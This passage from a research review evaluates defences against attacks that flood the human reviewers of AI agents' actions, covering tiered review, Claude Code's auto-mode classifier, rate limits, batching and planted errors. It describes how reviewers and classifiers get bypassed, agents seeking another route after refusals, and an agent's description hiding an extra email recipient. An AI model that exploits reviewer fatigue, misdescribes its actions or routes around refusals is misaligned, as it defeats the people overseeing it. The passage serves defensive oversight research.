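The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that floods don't happen. A successful flood ends with an authorised person approving an action, and a company could easily record that as an employee's mistake. Attackers may also have had little reason to flood the users of coding agents, who often approve almost everything or turn the prompts off. A payments department that requires a person to approve every large transfer would be a more natural target, but the approval data from Anthropic, Yu and colleagues, and Salerno and colleagues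 all come from software work.

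## How well the proposed defences work

There is no recorded case of an attacker flooding an agent's reviewers, so nobody can say how well OWASP's defences would work against a real attack. The evidence comes from simulations, a vendor's tests of its own product and a few experiments on people, mostly with no attacker involved.

### Risk-tiered review

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues that letting low-risk actions run automatically can improve safety as well as save time. Each request a reviewer handles leaves less attention for dangerous ones, so sending a reviewer more actions can let more harm through.

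Turan labelled 125 coding-agent actions, most of them hard cases, and used fixed rules and a language model to give each a risk score. Actions below a chosen score run automatically, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a harmful action, depends on l, the number of requests the reviewer has handled:

r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

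Here C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything up to C requests, and each further request lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

Suppose the reviewer's capacity, C, is 25 requests, and an attacker puts 50 harmless actions ahead of a harmful one. If a cautious system sends the reviewer 88% of the harmless actions, or 44, the harmful action is the 45th request. That is 20 over capacity, so the reviewer's reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6, and they miss the harmful action 40% of the time. If a system sends only 26% of the harmless actions, the harmful one is about the 14th request, which is well within capacity, and the model predicts that the reviewer won't miss it.

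The second system only delays the attack. The simulated attack succeeds 10% of the time with about 110 harmless actions and 80% of the time with about 250. The 2,000 requests in the expense example would overwhelm the reviewer under either system.

The worked case also assumes that the harmful action scores high enough to reach the reviewer. When Turan dropped that assumption and ran the whole set with the same capacity, the best setting sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% for sending every action. These figures depend on a deliberately hard set of actions, and the advantage of sending fewer actions follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, as the paper acknowledges.

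The formula assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which looks much too optimistic. Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, which is worse than the formula's most exhausted reviewer. As a crude correction, multiplying the formula's catch rate by 0.17 gives a miss rate of about 90% for the cautious system and 83% for the selective one. This reduces the benefit of sending fewer requests from 40 percentage points to 7.

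A second simulation also found only a small benefit from asking reviewers about selected actions instead of all of them. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, assumed that each prompt makes a reviewer more likely to approve the next one. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time when the system asked about everything and 62% when it asked about nothing. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, 31% succeeded, mostly through actions that ran without a prompt. The ranking of these policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue.

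Tests on people are less encouraging. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a test in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group decided on every action. For another, a model allowed eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached. Although this sorting was close to ideal, the second group blocked 54% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided on every action.

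A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence. They saw about 11 prompts each and blocked only 40% of the overreaching actions. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, and when the assistant did ask about an overreaching action, they approved it two times out of three.

Yan's results suggest that people don't automatically use the attention they save. They are weaker evidence about floods of requests, because 18 prompts are unlikely to exhaust anyone, and some participants may have been happy to pay $12 for insurance. Cutting a queue from 2,060 requests to 160 could still help a lot, but even reviewers with enough time need to know what to check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that participants in a 36-person study ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent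 defect.

### Automated review

Claude Code's auto mode is a tiered system already in wide use. In August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. Anthropic describes three tiers. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without review, as do actions that the user's narrower rules allow. File edits inside the project also run without review, because developers can inspect them through version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block it.

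The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons through the case and can clear it. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The second stage also cleared some actions it should have stopped. The full system missed 17% of Anthropic's 52 real cases of overstepping, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

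The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. Injected text therefore can't reach the classifier directly, which deals with one weakness of OWASP's trust scoring. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the code's history.

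In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode's 89% block rate on the testers' dangerous commands held steady in longer sessions. Auto mode let 116 of these commands through, and the testers had blocked only six of those. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also hired outside firms to attack the system. Apollo Research, an AI safety startup, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Those figures include attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic, but the new version also caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed in a set Anthropic never saw. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt-injection attempts, and none succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded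 against those models even with permission checks turned off, so the second test is weak evidence of how well the classifier works.

Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests. An independent test produced a much worse result. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target or acceptable risk was not. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and wrongly blocked 22 of the other 111 (20%). Anthropic has strengthened auto mode since then, and the prompts targeted its hardest task, judging whether the user has consented to an action. But people often give vague instructions, so the weakness also matters outside the test.

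Replacing the reviewer with a classifier also gives attackers a new target. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher got past auto mode in most of a small number of runs in August 2026. He recommends relying on operating-system isolation and limits on outgoing network traffic instead.

Running an agent in a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks it can reach, can also reduce the number of approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. A sandbox doesn't have to judge each action, but somebody has to configure it correctly, and many useful tasks need access to something outside it.

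In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. This stops an agent from trying indefinitely, but it gives the decision to a person just when the agent is behaving most suspiciously. If Anthropic's testers are representative, that person is a much weaker check than the classifier. When no person is available, Claude Code ends the session, which seems safer.

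Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its paid testers blocked few dangerous commands, but this may still be good advice, because an engineer about to change a live system has more reason to look closely. Anthropic has not published a test of reviewers in that position.

### Sorting by reversibility

A system could decide which actions to send to a person based on whether they can be undone. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, propose blocking some actions, allowing low-risk ones and sending the rest to a person, based on how reversible each action is and how much damage it could do. Salerno and colleagues suggest extra confirmation for actions that are hard to undo. No published experiment seems to have compared this approach with a general risk score.

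Sorting actions by whether they can be undone has one clear advantage over sorting them by risk because judgements of risk vary a lot. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes, one labelled 87 of 125 actions safe and another only 45. Whether a bank can recall a payment is closer to a question of fact, and text planted in an invoice can't change the answer.

But checking only whether an action can be undone misses some harms. Reading private messages changes no data, though the agent might later send their contents elsewhere. Software can also misjudge what a tool does. Yan tested a classifier that used tools' written descriptions to sort them by consequence, such as deleting or spending. In a simulation, a rule forbidding one kind of action failed to stop 14% of the tools that could perform it.

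A company can also make more of its actions reversible. For example, it could hold approved payments for a day, though this would also delay every genuine payment.

### Frequency thresholds

In an October 2026 simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, limiting requests cut the success rate of flooding from 100% of runs to between 45% and 60%. The figures depend on assumed human error rates. Limits give an attacker fewer chances, but the reviewer can still make a mistake on each remaining request. The researchers also examined ten agent runtimes, the software that runs agents. They could measure flooding in seven, and none of those limited requests within a run.

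How well a limit works depends on its settings. The defaults in Kodathala and colleagues' own system allow six calls a minute in each session, or 2,880 in an eight-hour day, which is more than the whole flooded expense queue. Another, much stricter setting allows only one pending request per session. It would give a clerk the full 8 minutes for each claim, but the attacker's filler would still crowd out most genuine claims, as it would under a daily cap.

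The system also locks an agent out after three refusals. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of prompts, so if the refusals don't have to be consecutive, an ordinary session would reach three after about 100 prompts. Counting only repeats of the same request would cause fewer lockouts but would be easier to defeat, because agents look for another route after a refusal, as Salerno and colleagues note. One person they interviewed refused several requests and then couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the limit they had set.

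### Batching and summaries

Mitchell and colleagues recommend batching, where an agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows the reviewer all the changes at once. This suits a draft or a separate copy of some code, but not payments, because the money would be gone before the review.

In the closest experiment, *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. Checks at intermediate points cut the time to finish a task by 13.54% compared with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. With a single check at the end, an early mistake can spoil all the later steps. The results favour smaller batches for ordinary errors, but the study didn't test whether people overlook a deliberately harmful action in a batch.

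A batch could easily hide a harmful action. If the flooded expense clerk received claims in groups of 50, each group would get about 12 minutes, which is still 14 seconds per claim. The clerk would gain time only by judging similar claims together, and the fraudulent claim might look similar to the rest. But some harmful actions are visible only in context. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. Its request to send the auditor a file looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent has copied the raw invoices into that file.

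Hossain and colleagues used four displays to test how much context to show reviewers. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, and half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions. The table gives the results for each display.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
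| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The extra benefit of organising it around the consequence is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. The better displays also took about twice as long to read as the short description. A clerk with 14 seconds per claim wouldn't have time to read any of them, so a company would have to shorten the queue before using them.

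In that study, separate software recorded what the agent did and supplied the facts for the summary. Kodathala and colleagues tested what happens when the agent writes the description instead, using 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw a card that trusted software had built from the actual request. In one case, the agent's description of an email left out an extra recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card.

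The card made the models refuse 16% of harmless requests, although placeholder text in the test caused most of those refusals. A larger limitation is that no people took part. In a separate simulation, approvers who believed the agent's explanation whenever they saw it let 54% of attacks through, with or without the trusted card. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%. OWASP's advice to use AI-written explanations would therefore be safer if it required the facts to come from the request itself and hid the agent's own explanation from reviewers.

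Accurate records can still produce an incomplete summary. Hossain and colleagues tested their recording software separately, and it detected 89% of violations. A reviewer's summary would have left out the rest. They warn that a confident but wrong summary could itself cause automation bias, and they have not yet tested whether people would notice that a summary was wrong.

### Rotation, breaks and planted errors

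OWASP suggests spreading reviews across several people. Mitchell and colleagues propose compulsory breaks, shifts for long or high-stakes tasks, and rotating people between work with and without AI. They also propose keeping reviewers separate from anyone who benefits from an approval, and dropping productivity targets that reward speed. They base these ideas on research in other fields. No published study seems to have tested rotation or breaks on people who approve agents' actions.

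Rest would have made little difference in Anthropic's experiment, because even fresh testers approved most of the dangerous commands. It may help more in jobs where reviewers perform well when fresh.

Planted errors look more promising. Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding known mistakes to an agent's output and treating a miss as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a rotation or retraining. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a similar test for approvals, in which the system blocks each planted action before it takes effect. A company could estimate its own reviewers' miss rate this way. Planting errors might also improve detection directly, as it did in Becker and colleagues' visual search experiments.

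In the flooded expense queue, planting about 107 claims would raise the share of bad requests from 0.05% to 5% and make the queue only about 5% longer. The planted claims would have to resemble real fraud, or reviewers would learn to spot the tests rather than the fraud. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could reuse to judge employees' performance.
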